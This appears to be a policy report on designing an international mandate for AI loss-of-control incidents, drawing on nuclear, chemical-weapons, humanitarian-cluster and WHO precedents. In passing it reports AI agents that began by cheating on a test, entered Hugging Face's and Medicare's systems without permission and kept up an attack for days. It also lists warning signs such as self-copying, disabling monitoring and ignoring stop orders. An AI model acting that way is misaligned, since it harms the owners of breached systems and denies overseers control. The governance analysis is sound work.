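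At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI companies, regulators and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the meeting. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for frontier AI, which changes constantly and has little history of incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing thresholds. Participants acknowledged that any threshold involves a judgement about how safe is safe enough, which a precise number can hide.

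AI companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* suggested that a working group of the future UN panel could agree on a definition of risk and propose thresholds. The Panel has since defined loss of control, but its brief does not estimate how likely a severe case is or recommend when states should act.

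### Can any definition last?

Some will object that it is too early to write a legal definition because the science will overtake it, and there is good evidence for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed its wording within a year. In February it judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause a loss of control, and five months later OpenAI's agents kept up an attack for days. Too narrow a definition could excuse companies from reporting a new kind of failure, and states might need years to renegotiate it.

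A mandate can deal with much of this by stating the general duty in its main text and putting the detailed criteria in an annex that is easier to change. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks work partly this way, with four questions that help a state decide whether to notify the organization. Some AI proposals already include a revision procedure. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty whose parties would meet at least once a year to review its compute threshold, and cite researchers who would revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

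The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, has published criteria that could serve as a starting point for a definition. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists warning behaviours such as deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, IST treated the presence of OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face's systems as documented evidence of such behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Risk* also sets out warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. Levels suit loss of control because IST's researchers expect it to develop gradually, as they explained in *Q&A* (2026).

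A revision procedure can still fail if every state must agree to a change, because a state that hosts a leading developer can block any criterion that its company has just met. If a majority can impose changes, that same state may refuse to join. The International Maritime Organization avoids some of this trouble in its ship safety rules by letting many technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough states object. A similar rule for the annex would at least prevent states from blocking a change by failing to respond.

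### A model clause

A clause for a mandate could read:

> A state shall notify the lead body within 24 hours if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in or affecting its territory has met any criterion in the annex for escaping human direction, constraint or shutdown. This duty also covers unreleased systems and near misses. The state need not prove intent or damage. The lead body may request evidence. The parties shall review the criteria every year.

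The duty falls on states because an international mandate normally binds states, not companies. Each state would need a national law requiring its companies to report quickly enough. The phrase "in or affecting its territory" covers both the state where the system runs and the state where it does damage, so neither can assume the other will report. In the Medicare case, the United States would have had to notify as soon as it had grounds to, even if Australia did not yet know.

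"Reasonable grounds" sets a low standard of evidence. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do, so a state that waited for certainty could wait too long. Some reports will turn out to be false alarms. The state makes the first decision, and the lead body can then request evidence to check it. A request does not give the body a right to inspect, so a state that wants to hide an incident could still refuse.

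Meeting one criterion is enough, which removes the ambiguity in the Panel's "or". Under the annex, an agent might meet a criterion by entering an outside system without permission, copying itself to a new server, disabling its monitoring or continuing to run after an order to stop. The annex would also define a near miss as an attempt that only the last safeguard or luck prevented. The Hugging Face incident would meet the first criterion. A model that only lied to its testers would meet none, unless the parties added deception at their yearly review. The phrase "released or not" ensures that the definition covers models in testing. Because a state need not prove intent or damage, it can report a suspected misuse case before anyone knows who, if anybody, is in control.

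## Should the mandate cover only catastrophic risk?

The model clause covers one kind of event, an AI system escaping human control. States could assign this risk to a body with no other work, or to one that also handles jobs, bias, privacy and poorer countries' access to AI. The choice affects which governments will want to join and how easily anyone can tell whether the body is doing its job.

### The case for a narrow mandate

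A body responsible only for catastrophic risk is easier to judge than one charged with making AI safe and beneficial, which could point to progress on some part of its task in any year. After an incident, governments can check whether the narrower body passed on the warning and how long that took. But catastrophes are rare, so an ineffective body could look successful for a long time, and governments would have to judge it mostly on near misses and drills.

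Few people can reconstruct an escaped agent's behaviour from its logs, and AI companies pay them far more than international organisations can. A narrow mandate would keep the ones the body hired on one task. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that covering many AI issues could spread the UN's resources too thinly to match the technical depth of a specialised body. They added that a wider scope gives governments more to disagree about, and so more ways to derail the work.

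Governments with very different politics can also support a narrow aim. The first signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the September appeal for a new international institution, included the leaders of Denmark, Germany, Kazakhstan and Kenya and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. They all agreed that AI must remain under human control, though they would struggle to agree on what a chatbot may say about a head of state or when the police may use facial recognition.

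The signatories gave up little by signing, because few of them host a leading developer. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposes that Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek guardrails against loss of control, but accepts that this needs the support of both countries. A narrow aim helps states with different values to agree, but there is little sign yet that it persuades the United States and China, whose consent matters most.

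### What states asked for at Bridgetown

Most governments have worries about AI other than catastrophic risk. On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua reported that it drew more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society (Tan 2026, in Chinese).

Summit participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the summit urged governments, businesses, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

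According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the September appeal, but her ministry's account of the main message also included sharing AI's benefits more evenly. The appeal included a request that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Even governments that want a body for frontier risk seem to expect that they must offer something else as well.

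UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A body concerned only with frontier models would ask most of these countries for money and votes while giving their officials little to do. Pouget and colleagues expected a narrow scope to frustrate governments, including those of China and France, that fear missing out on AI more than they fear the technology. The first international report on advanced AI covered only risks, and Ireland's representative dissented, calling its tone "excessively negative".

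A broad mandate lets governments exchange concessions. A country with no AI industry might accept reporting duties in return for computing power, and a country with a large AI industry might pay for that computing power to get earlier warnings.

Capacity also matters for safety. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued at the summit that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. A state also needs that capacity to report incidents under the model clause, since it has to recognise an incident first. When asked, Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. So small states care about agents that escape control, but they also want compensation and a way to protect themselves.

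Another argument for breadth is that catastrophic risks can grow out of ordinary failures. The attack on Hugging Face began with an attempt to cheat on a test, and such cheating is a common fault in AI models. The Panel warned in its November brief on capacity-building that models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A criminal refused help with a weapon in English might therefore get that help in another language. The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, go further and want "AI safety" to include social, political and economic effects.

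This argument supports a broad duty to monitor, but it does not show that the body responsible for alerting ministers to emergencies should also deal with biased hiring software. A body with a narrow mandate could collect evidence about AI systems that cheat on tests or have weak safeguards, and leave the everyday consequences of these problems to others.

### Three bodies that control weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had two tasks under its statute since 1957. It must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and it must try to ensure that its help serves no military purpose. It carries out the second task through safeguards, which are inspections and accounting used to check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons.

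The International Atomic Energy Agency's broad mandate won it wide support. About 180 states belong to the agency, and many of them have no nuclear power plants but receive help with cancer treatment or crop research. Rich countries have considered this aid worth funding. The United States was the leading donor although it received none, according to *Report to Congress on Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997). However, the aid does not fully explain why states accept inspections, because a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept them.

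The drawback has been a permanent argument over priorities. In *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, Findlay (2016) said the balance between safeguards and technical aid had for many years been the greatest source of budget disputes among members. In 1971, after developing countries complained about paying to inspect an industry that belonged mostly to rich countries, the agency gave poorer members a discount on safeguards costs. It is not due to finish phasing out the discount until 2030. Roberts observed that conflicting goals sometimes slow the agency's adoption of better inspection tools, and that it is unclear which goal should come first.

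Promotion may also have undermined control. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that states that received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. But states that already wanted weapons may have asked for more of that help. Hymans (2011), in the journal *Security Studies*, argued that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper developing countries' ability to build a bomb. The dispute matters for AI because shared computing power can train dangerous models as well as medical ones.

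The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which opened in The Hague in 1997, has a much narrower job. It verifies that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. Its 193 members include the United States, Russia, China and Iran, despite their many other disagreements. The job also had a clear test of success, and in July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed.

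The OPCW's narrow mandate did not keep politics out of its work. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its weapons, but the OPCW's investigators later blamed Syrian forces for further chemical attacks. When members voted in 2018 to let the organisation name those responsible for such attacks, Russia opposed it. A body with a narrow mandate can also run out of work. Now that the declared stockpiles have been destroyed, OPCW members have had to decide how many inspectors they still need.

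The nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna has an even narrower mandate. Its monitoring stations are designed to detect nuclear explosions, and they detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. Because the stations also record earthquakes every day, staff can tell that the system works even in years when nobody tests a bomb. A body responsible for catastrophic AI risk would need similar evidence that its own system works in years without a catastrophe.

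But the organisation is still officially provisional. Its treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Until then, the organisation cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test. The ratification rule is largely responsible for the delay, but the treaty's narrow subject was clearly not enough to persuade the major powers to ratify. The organisation has since widened the use of its data by sharing it with tsunami warning centres.

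The OPCW could have a narrow mandate partly because few governments wanted to keep the chemical weapons it bans. Nearly every government wants AI, which makes it more like nuclear energy than nerve gas. The IAEA's bargain, in which states accept safeguards and get help with peaceful nuclear technology, is therefore more relevant, and so are the disputes over it.

### Two scientific assessments instead of one

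Pouget and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the choice, at least for the duty to monitor. Their paper followed a workshop with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it in August 2024. They concluded that no single process could be fast, scientifically independent and acceptable to every government, so they recommended two processes.

The UN would run the broad report, which would cover benefits as well as risks. Governments would help write it, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 195 states approve the summary line by line. That process typically takes five to seven years, but governments find it harder to dismiss conclusions they have approved. Independent scientists would write the narrow report, on the risks of advanced AI alone, at least once a year. Governments would have little say over its conclusions,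 though they could endorse the questions it addresses.

The narrow report would need a permanent home outside the UN. Pouget and colleagues considered three: the group of AI safety institutes that became the Network, the OECD, and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries. On global inclusion, they rated the institutes weak, the OECD mixed, and the Council strong, though they considered the Council's funding less certain. The teams writing the two reports could share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

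Governments have since built something like both. The UN's half is the Panel, which covers seven domains. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and governments do not approve their text line by line. This makes the Panel faster than the body the paper recommended, as its brief on the Hugging Face incident showed, but it also gives governments less of a stake in the findings.

The narrow track is the *International AI Safety Report*, published in full in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute still provided the secretariat for the second edition, and none of the three candidates had taken the report over by then. The United States did not endorse that edition, so a narrow scope did not secure American support here either. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel, which makes it easier to share findings but leaves the two tracks less independent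 of each other than the proposal intended.

Both halves only assess evidence, and two scientific reports can be useful even if they disagree. But if two bodies had a duty to warn, each could wait for the other to give the warning, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

### A broad body with a protected unit

States could also put a catastrophic-risk unit inside a broad body and protect its staff and funding. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) designed a scientific version of this in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, before the UN decided the Panel's form. One of their four proposed working groups would cover capabilities and risks, including loss of control. The others would cover AI's impacts, access to AI, and its use for the UN's development goals.

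Each group would have 15 to 20 experts and could approve and publish its own preliminary drafts, so the risk group would not have to wait for the others. Its findings would be less protected in the annual report, because a council of 40 states could change the wording by a two-thirds majority and soften findings it disliked.

The unit may lose out on funding to other work. Nuclear security, the work of keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, lost out this way at the IAEA. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the agency's statute does not mention nuclear security, many developing countries resisted expanding it, and political support came mainly after shocks such as the September 11 attacks. In 2002 the agency considered compulsory contributions for this work but chose a voluntary fund with no target amounts. Members have never agreed to change that, according to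 *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (Mayhew and Kirsten, 2023).

Voluntary contributions keep such a unit running, but donors can then influence its work. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* warns that this kind of funding can distort the balance of interests in the International Atomic Energy Agency. For AI, the most likely donors would include the countries whose companies the unit might have to criticise.

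The unit may instead take over the whole body. Safeguards became the IAEA's largest programme in the late 1970s and made up 39% of the regular budget it requested for 2024 and 2025. Davenport (2022) notes in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* that people associate the agency above all with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, despite its broad mandate. Safeguards work has not fully taken over the IAEA, since its other programmes have survived. A new AI body with a few dozen analysts would be more vulnerable to this, because one incident like the Hugging Face breach could occupy all of them for months.

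Each failure makes the other more likely. Governments that joined for help with development will vote against money for the unit if they expect it to displace their programmes. A guarantee would therefore have to protect both kinds of work, for instance by setting minimum shares of the compulsory budget for emergency work and for capacity-building, and requiring a large majority to change them. The head of the unit would also need the right to issue a warning without asking the council first, because otherwise the council could block warnings even from a unit with enough money.

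### What a narrow owner could offer poorer states

A body with a narrow mandate can still offer most countries something. Members of the OPCW have a right to request help if somebody attacks or threatens them with chemical weapons, which gives a state without such weapons a reason to join. A body responsible for catastrophic AI risk could promise every member prompt warnings and technical help during an attack. It could also train officials to recognise incidents and to test models in local languages. This support would help the body do its job, because it would depend on states to report incidents.

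Regional pools of chips, by contrast, would mostly serve research and business, and deciding who gets them would bring budget disputes like the IAEA's into a body that has to act within hours. The separate Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that Guterres has proposed would be better suited to run them. Governments could still make the trade by negotiating the fund and the owner as one package, with neither taking effect until both have money.

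## What do humanitarian lead agencies show?

Aid agencies have tried naming one agency to lead work that several of them could do. Since 2005, they have used the cluster approach, which groups organisations by the main need they work on in an emergency, such as health or shelter. One named agency leads the international work in each group, or cluster, and has a written duty to step in when nobody else does.

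### Darfur and the missing owners

By spring 2004, war in Darfur, in western Sudan, had driven more than a million people from their homes. Sudan's government lifted most of its restrictions on aid workers in May, but enough money to help did not arrive until late summer. Jan Egeland, then the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, described the delay in Forced Migration Review's *Towards a stronger humanitarian response system*. He added that agencies were often reluctant to help people displaced within their own country because this fell outside their core mandates.

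The slow response led Egeland to commission a review, according to ICVA's *Talk Back* (2005), the newsletter of a network of aid charities. Four consultants did the review between February and June 2005. Their report, *Humanitarian Response Review* (Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues, 2005), found gaps in the protection of civilians, water and sanitation, shelter, nutrition and camp management. Camps lacked "a clear sense of ownership", so charities ended up doing work beyond their competence. The consultants recommended naming a lead organisation for each sector.

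Naming a lead agency would not have brought money to Darfur any sooner. The UN therefore planned at the same time to add $450 million in grants to its emergency fund, which until then had been a $50 million loan facility.

### Nine sectors, no treaty

An existing body, the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), adopted the cluster approach. The IASC brings together UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and groups of charities. It dates from June 1992, as Refworld's *Inter-Agency Standing Committee* (2023) notes, and followed a UN General Assembly resolution on humanitarian aid. Egeland launched the review under the same resolution, according to the terms of reference that IASC (2014) put online.

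Nine working groups met between mid-July and the end of August 2005, and each proposed a lead. The heads of the member organisations adopted the approach on 12 September and confirmed the leads in December. The World Health Organization (WHO) took health, the children's agency UNICEF took nutrition and water, and the World Food Programme took logistics. The refugee agency UNHCR took protection, shelter and camps for people who had fled conflict within their own country. According to IASC's *Humanitarian Reform, Action Plan* (2005), the original idea was to name leads only where the response had clear shortcomings. Food aid, for example, did not get a cluster because it already had a lead.

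The Committee could do this without a treaty because it gave nobody power over a state or another agency. Each lead used its own mandate, staff and fundraising, and had no authority to "direct or supervise" its partners (IASC, *Synthesis Report on Cluster Working Groups*, 2005).

The Committee also accepted exceptions. The telecommunications group decided that no single agency could take responsibility for its sector, so three agencies divided the work. The international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation agreed to convene the shelter cluster after natural disasters but refused to be a provider of last resort or to answer to the UN.

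This speed caused problems. *Cluster Approach Evaluation* (Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues, 2007) found that two years later, most of the Committee's members had still not written the approach into their own rules. Non-UN members complained that Egeland and the UN's humanitarian office had pushed it through.

### From activation to closure

A cluster can start after a sudden disaster, or when agencies and the host government identify a major gap. The Humanitarian Coordinator, the UN official who coordinates aid in a country, can also propose one. Any member of the Committee may ask for one to be activated, according to IASC's *Questions and Answers on the Cluster Approach* (2006).

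In a major new emergency, the Humanitarian Coordinator should propose leads within 24 hours if possible. The Emergency Relief Coordinator then consults the global leads and makes sure that everyone agrees. The lead in a country is usually the global lead, but another agency can take the job if it is stronger there.

The lead has to assess needs, find gaps and get other organisations to commit to filling them. It also plans, monitors the work, applies common standards and helps raise money. It answers to the Humanitarian Coordinator, who answers to the Emergency Relief Coordinator. If a lead does badly, the Humanitarian Coordinator can consult it and then propose a different arrangement. The other organisations in the cluster do not answer to the lead unless they have agreed to.

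The rules for closing a cluster were vaguer. The Committee expected some clusters, such as telecommunications, to end with the emergency phase, and others to hand their work to longer-term recovery programmes. Every cluster was supposed to plan for this and set measurable benchmarks. But Steets, Grünewald and colleagues found in *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report* (2010) that clusters often had no exit strategy or wrote one too late.

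### The provider of last resort

The September 2005 decision required the lead to make sure that others did the work and to act as "the provider of last resort", and it set no limits on this duty to step in. IASC's draft *Generic Terms of Reference for Cluster Leads at the Country Level* (January 2006) imposed the duty just as firmly and offered leads only some help with raising money.

IASC soon recognised limits to this duty. In April, its *Initial OCHA Observations on Implementation of the Cluster Approach* (2006) said the duty should not be "negotiable", but acknowledged that funding, security and access constrained it. In November, IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006) made the duty "subject to access, security and availability of funding". It said the lead "may need to commit itself" to filling a critical gap if nobody else did.

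IASC's *Operational Guidance on the Concept of 'Provider of Last Resort'* (2008) kept all three limits but strengthened the verb. Where conditions allow, the lead "must be ready to ensure the provision of services". Most of the weakening of the duty therefore happened in the first 14 months, and the 2008 text reversed a little of it.

IASC's *Operational Guidance on Responsibilities of Cluster/Sector Leads and OCHA in Information Management* (2008, since updated) says the definition changed again in 2011. As worded in Logistics Cluster's *Humanitarian Response Architecture*, the definition also requires the gap to appear in the country's humanitarian response plan. Planners can therefore narrow the duty by leaving a need out of the plan.

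Even with these limits, a lead must first call on its partners to fill a gap. If they don't, and it has money and safe access, it must be ready to fill the gap itself. If it lacks money, it must keep working with the Humanitarian Coordinator and donors to find some. If it lacks access, it must keep pressing for it and explain publicly what is preventing it.

This is much weaker than what a central bank offers in a banking panic, because the bank can create the money it lends, while an aid agency has to ask donors for money. But an agency with this duty can no longer say that the problem is someone else's responsibility.

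### What the two evaluations found

Stoddard and colleagues did field research in Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia and Uganda, and desk reviews of six sudden emergencies. They interviewed more than 400 people and received 334 survey responses. They did not interview people who received aid, and for Somalia they spoke mainly to staff in Nairobi, so the evaluation is better evidence about how agencies behaved than about whether people got more help.

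Some gaps narrowed. UNHCR had no presence in southern and central Somalia before it became a lead, and afterwards it built a network of more than 30 local partners there. In northern Uganda, two organisations found they were running the same kind of programme in one region, and one moved to an area that had none. In the survey, 68% of respondents thought clusters filled gaps better than earlier arrangements had.

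Lead agencies had a much worse record as providers of last resort. Stoddard and colleagues found no case in which a lead had acted as one or a country team had asked it to. The need existed, since Somalia had huge gaps. Leads pressed donors and partners to do more but did not use their own budgets. Nobody had decided how severe a gap had to be to trigger the duty, or who could invoke it.

Accountability was also weak. The evaluators answered no to all five questions they asked, including whether Humanitarian Coordinators had a way to judge a sector's performance and whether they had shown they could replace a poor lead.

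The second evaluation covered Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Myanmar, the occupied Palestinian territory and Uganda. All six had clusters, so Steets and colleagues had no country without clusters for comparison. They looked for comparisons between regions instead, and warned that they could not measure the effect on people's lives. They found less duplication, more predictable leadership, and better coverage in some areas, including water, nutrition and child protection. But lead agencies were still only weakly accountable to Humanitarian Coordinators, and clusters largely excluded local organisations and authorities.

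Global appeals for the cluster approach had raised over $57 million, and coordination cost several million dollars a year in each country. Together this came to less than 1% of humanitarian aid. Coordination also took staff time, and in Somalia the health cluster alone had nine different meetings. After five years, Steets and colleagues concluded that the benefits already "slightly outweigh" the costs.

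Humanitarian funding has since become much scarcer. The United States, long the largest donor, cut its aid sharply in 2025, and several European governments cut theirs too. That March, Tom Fletcher, who now holds Egeland's old post, launched a "humanitarian reset" to simplify the system. It included plans to combine some clusters, such as shelter and camp management. In April he announced that the UN's humanitarian office would cut about a fifth of its staff. In June the UN reduced its 2025 appeal from $44 billion to $29 billion to focus on the most urgent needs, but donors gave only about $12 billion that year. For 2026 it asked for $33 billion, with $23 billion of that as the first priority.

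These cuts show the flaw in the funding limit. Leads are most likely to be excused from acting when other agencies are also short of money, which is when people most need a provider of last resort.

### A cluster assignment for AI

States could divide the response to an escaped AI system in the same way. None of the bodies below has this job today, and other choices are possible.

| Task | Lead | First job in an emergency |
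|---|---|---|
| Detection | UK AI Security Institute | Collect reports and ask developers to check their logs |
| Containment advice | Safety institute of the developer's home country | Tell victims and hosting companies how to block the system |
| Public warning | International Telecommunication Union | Alert every government, then the public |
| Recovery | UN Development Programme | Find experts for countries that have too few |

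The British institute can lead on detection because it already tests frontier models. The home country's institute is most likely to know the developer's engineers and models, but it may be reluctant to embarrass a national champion. The Committee faced a similar conflict in 2005, when UNHCR feared that protecting people inside their own country could undermine their right to seek asylum abroad. It agreed that UNHCR would propose another lead in such cases. For AI, the British institute could take over if the home institute had a conflict of interest or failed to reply within a few hours. If the developer were British, another country's institute would have to substitute.

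The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, already leads the part of a UN programme that gets disaster warnings to the public. It knows little about frontier models, so it would depend on the detection lead for the content of a warning. The UN Development Programme has offices in most developing countries and led early recovery under the cluster approach. It would arrange help, and computer emergency teams would do the technical work.

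Four leads could still each wait for another to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma. To prevent this, the UN Secretary-General would have to name one official they all answered to, as cluster leads answer to the Emergency Relief Coordinator. That official's office would be the owner. It would activate the arrangement when a state reported a loss of control or the detection lead found good evidence of one. It would end the arrangement once the developer and the hosting companies had confirmed that no copies were still running and a set period had passed without new activity.

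The detection lead could have asked every frontier developer to search its logs on the day Hugging Face announced its breach. OpenAI might then have identified its own agents up to four days sooner, though this would still have been too late to prevent the attack. The arrangement might have helped Australia more, because OpenAI would have known whom to call about the Medicare intrusion.

### What last resort could mean

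The World Food Programme can hire its own trucks if nobody else will deliver food, but no international body can shut down a model on a company's servers. If an AI mandate copied the humanitarian condition "subject to access", the lead agency would be excused from the start, because it would never have access.

A better mandate would separate what the lead can do alone from what needs somebody else's cooperation. It would oblige the lead to do the following, in this order:

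1. Reach a person at the developer and at each hosting company who has the authority to shut the system down.
2. If they refuse or don't reply, ask the governments with authority over them to order a shutdown.
3. Tell other states how to protect themselves, for example by cancelling stolen passwords and cutting off affected networks.
4. Publish who received a request to act and how they responded, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

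Each step would need a deadline, because the cluster guidance never made clear when the duty to step in began. The first two steps could be completed within hours. The fourth is like an aid agency explaining why it cannot reach a town, but it would be harder because the lead might have to criticise a government that funds it.

The developer would still be responsible for shutting the system down, and national law would have to require it. If the developer failed, the lead would, as a last resort, warn and help everyone else. The lead would need staff on duty at night but no warehouses or aircraft, so a shortage of money would be a weaker excuse than it is in humanitarian work.

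### Where the comparison fails

Cluster leads already had people and supplies in the field, though often not enough. Stoddard and colleagues called it a "persistent fallacy" that an agency can coordinate well where it has almost no operations of its own. They argued that others will not trust its judgement. This counts against giving the job of containment advice to a diplomatic office that has never tested a model. It also raises doubts about the telecommunications union, which would be announcing other people's findings.

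The victims of a war or an earthquake are usually visible. Darfur was in the headlines by April 2004, and any agency could see that people needed shelter. But the victims of an escaped AI agent may not notice it, as the Medicare case showed, so an AI cluster would often depend on the company at fault to report the emergency.

Several humanitarian agencies could deliver water or run a camp, so naming a lead determined which one was responsible. Naming a lead for an escaped AI system would determine only who warns and helps other countries, because the system's developer or host is responsible for shutting it down.

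The timescales also differ. After the 2006 earthquake near Yogyakarta in Indonesia, clusters had staff in the region within 72 hours, which Stoddard and colleagues counted as a success. In Lebanon that year, the shelter coordinator did not reach the field until three weeks after the ceasefire. An AI agent can do much of its damage in three days, so states would have to choose the leads and test the contact lists beforehand. The clusters had a preparedness target of being ready for three major new emergencies a year, two of them at once. By 2007 only the logistics cluster said it could meet the target in full, and nobody had tested that with an exercise.

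The cluster approach also binds agencies rather than governments. A state could ignore all four AI leads without breaking any promise of its own, whereas WHO's members are legally required to report certain disease outbreaks.

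## What does the WHO's role in epidemics show?

The International Health Regulations legally require nearly every state to tell WHO about dangerous outbreaks, and WHO is responsible for warning the others. Few international arrangements are closer to what a body dealing with loss of control over AI would have to do. The Regulations have also been used in several major emergencies, so their weaknesses are well documented.

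### How SARS changed the rules

The Regulations of 1969 covered six diseases, and from 1981 only cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. In November 2002, people in southern China began to fall ill with a new kind of pneumonia, later named SARS. The Regulations did not cover SARS, so China had no duty under them to report it. The government made its first official report to WHO on 11 February 2003. Ten days later, a doctor from the region took the virus to a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800.

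WHO's members called for a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995 but made slow progress until SARS. They adopted the new Regulations in May 2005, and these took effect in June 2007. The new Regulations cover any event that could become an international health emergency, whatever its cause, rather than a short list of diseases. In *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025) count the new duties to detect events, raise the alert and respond among the revision's hallmarks.

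WHO lists its responsibilities under the Regulations as monitoring outbreaks worldwide, passing information to its members, helping them build and assess their defences, and deciding whether an event is an international emergency. These give it clear duties to watch and to warn. It also offers help in an emergency, but the Regulations do not require it to step in when nobody else does. It reports to its members every year, and they can criticise it, but there is no set penalty if it fails.

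### From a contact point to an emergency

The amended text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), requires each state to name a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO must keep its own contact points open too, and states must confirm their details every year. The Medicare intrusion in Australia shows why this matters, because OpenAI told Australia about it through a public mailbox.

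When something happens, national officials apply a test from Annex 2 of the Regulations. They must always report a case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For other events of possible international concern, they ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
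4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. The guidance makes it easy to answer yes early. An outbreak can count as serious with few or no human cases, and enquiries from foreign officials or international media are enough to answer yes to the fourth question.

A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. Officials are supposed to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a state can follow the rules and still notify the WHO three days after the news reaches the capital. If a local clinic mistakes the disease for malaria, the 24-hour period does not start.

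WHO can use reports from sources such as doctors and newspapers without waiting for a state to notify it, but it must ask the state concerned to verify them before acting on them. The state has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If the state refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share its information with other states. It cannot send in investigators without the state's permission.

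WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the affected state. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must consult the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts that should include at least one nominated by that state. The state can put its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

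After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. These expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

| Step | Who acts | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a contact point open | Every state | Yes |
| Apply the Annex 2 test | The affected state | Yes |
| Notify within 24 hours of assessment | The affected state | Yes |
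| Reply to a request for verification | The affected state | Yes |
| Accept WHO's help | The affected state | No |
| Declare an emergency | The Director-General | States cannot veto it, but it adds few firm duties |
| Follow temporary recommendations | All states | No, they are "non-binding advice" |

States have therefore accepted duties to provide information but have kept control over what they do with it. Even the binding steps carry no penalty. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have agreed to it in advance, and a new committee on implementation must be "non-punitive".

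### Three emergencies

| Emergency | Earliest known spread | First signal at WHO | Declaration | Delay after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | December 2013 | 23 March 2014, WHO's first public notice | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | Mid-February 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days |

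WHO knew of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea by March 2014, but more than 900 people had died by the time it declared an emergency. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that in June officials had worried that a declaration might anger the affected countries and harm their economies. In July 2015, an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, blamed WHO for lacking both the capacity and the culture to run an emergency response. The panel could not explain why warnings from May and June had led to so little action. It also blamed governments, because many had never built the defences that the International Health Regulations required, and nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, according to WHO estimates cited by PolitiFact.

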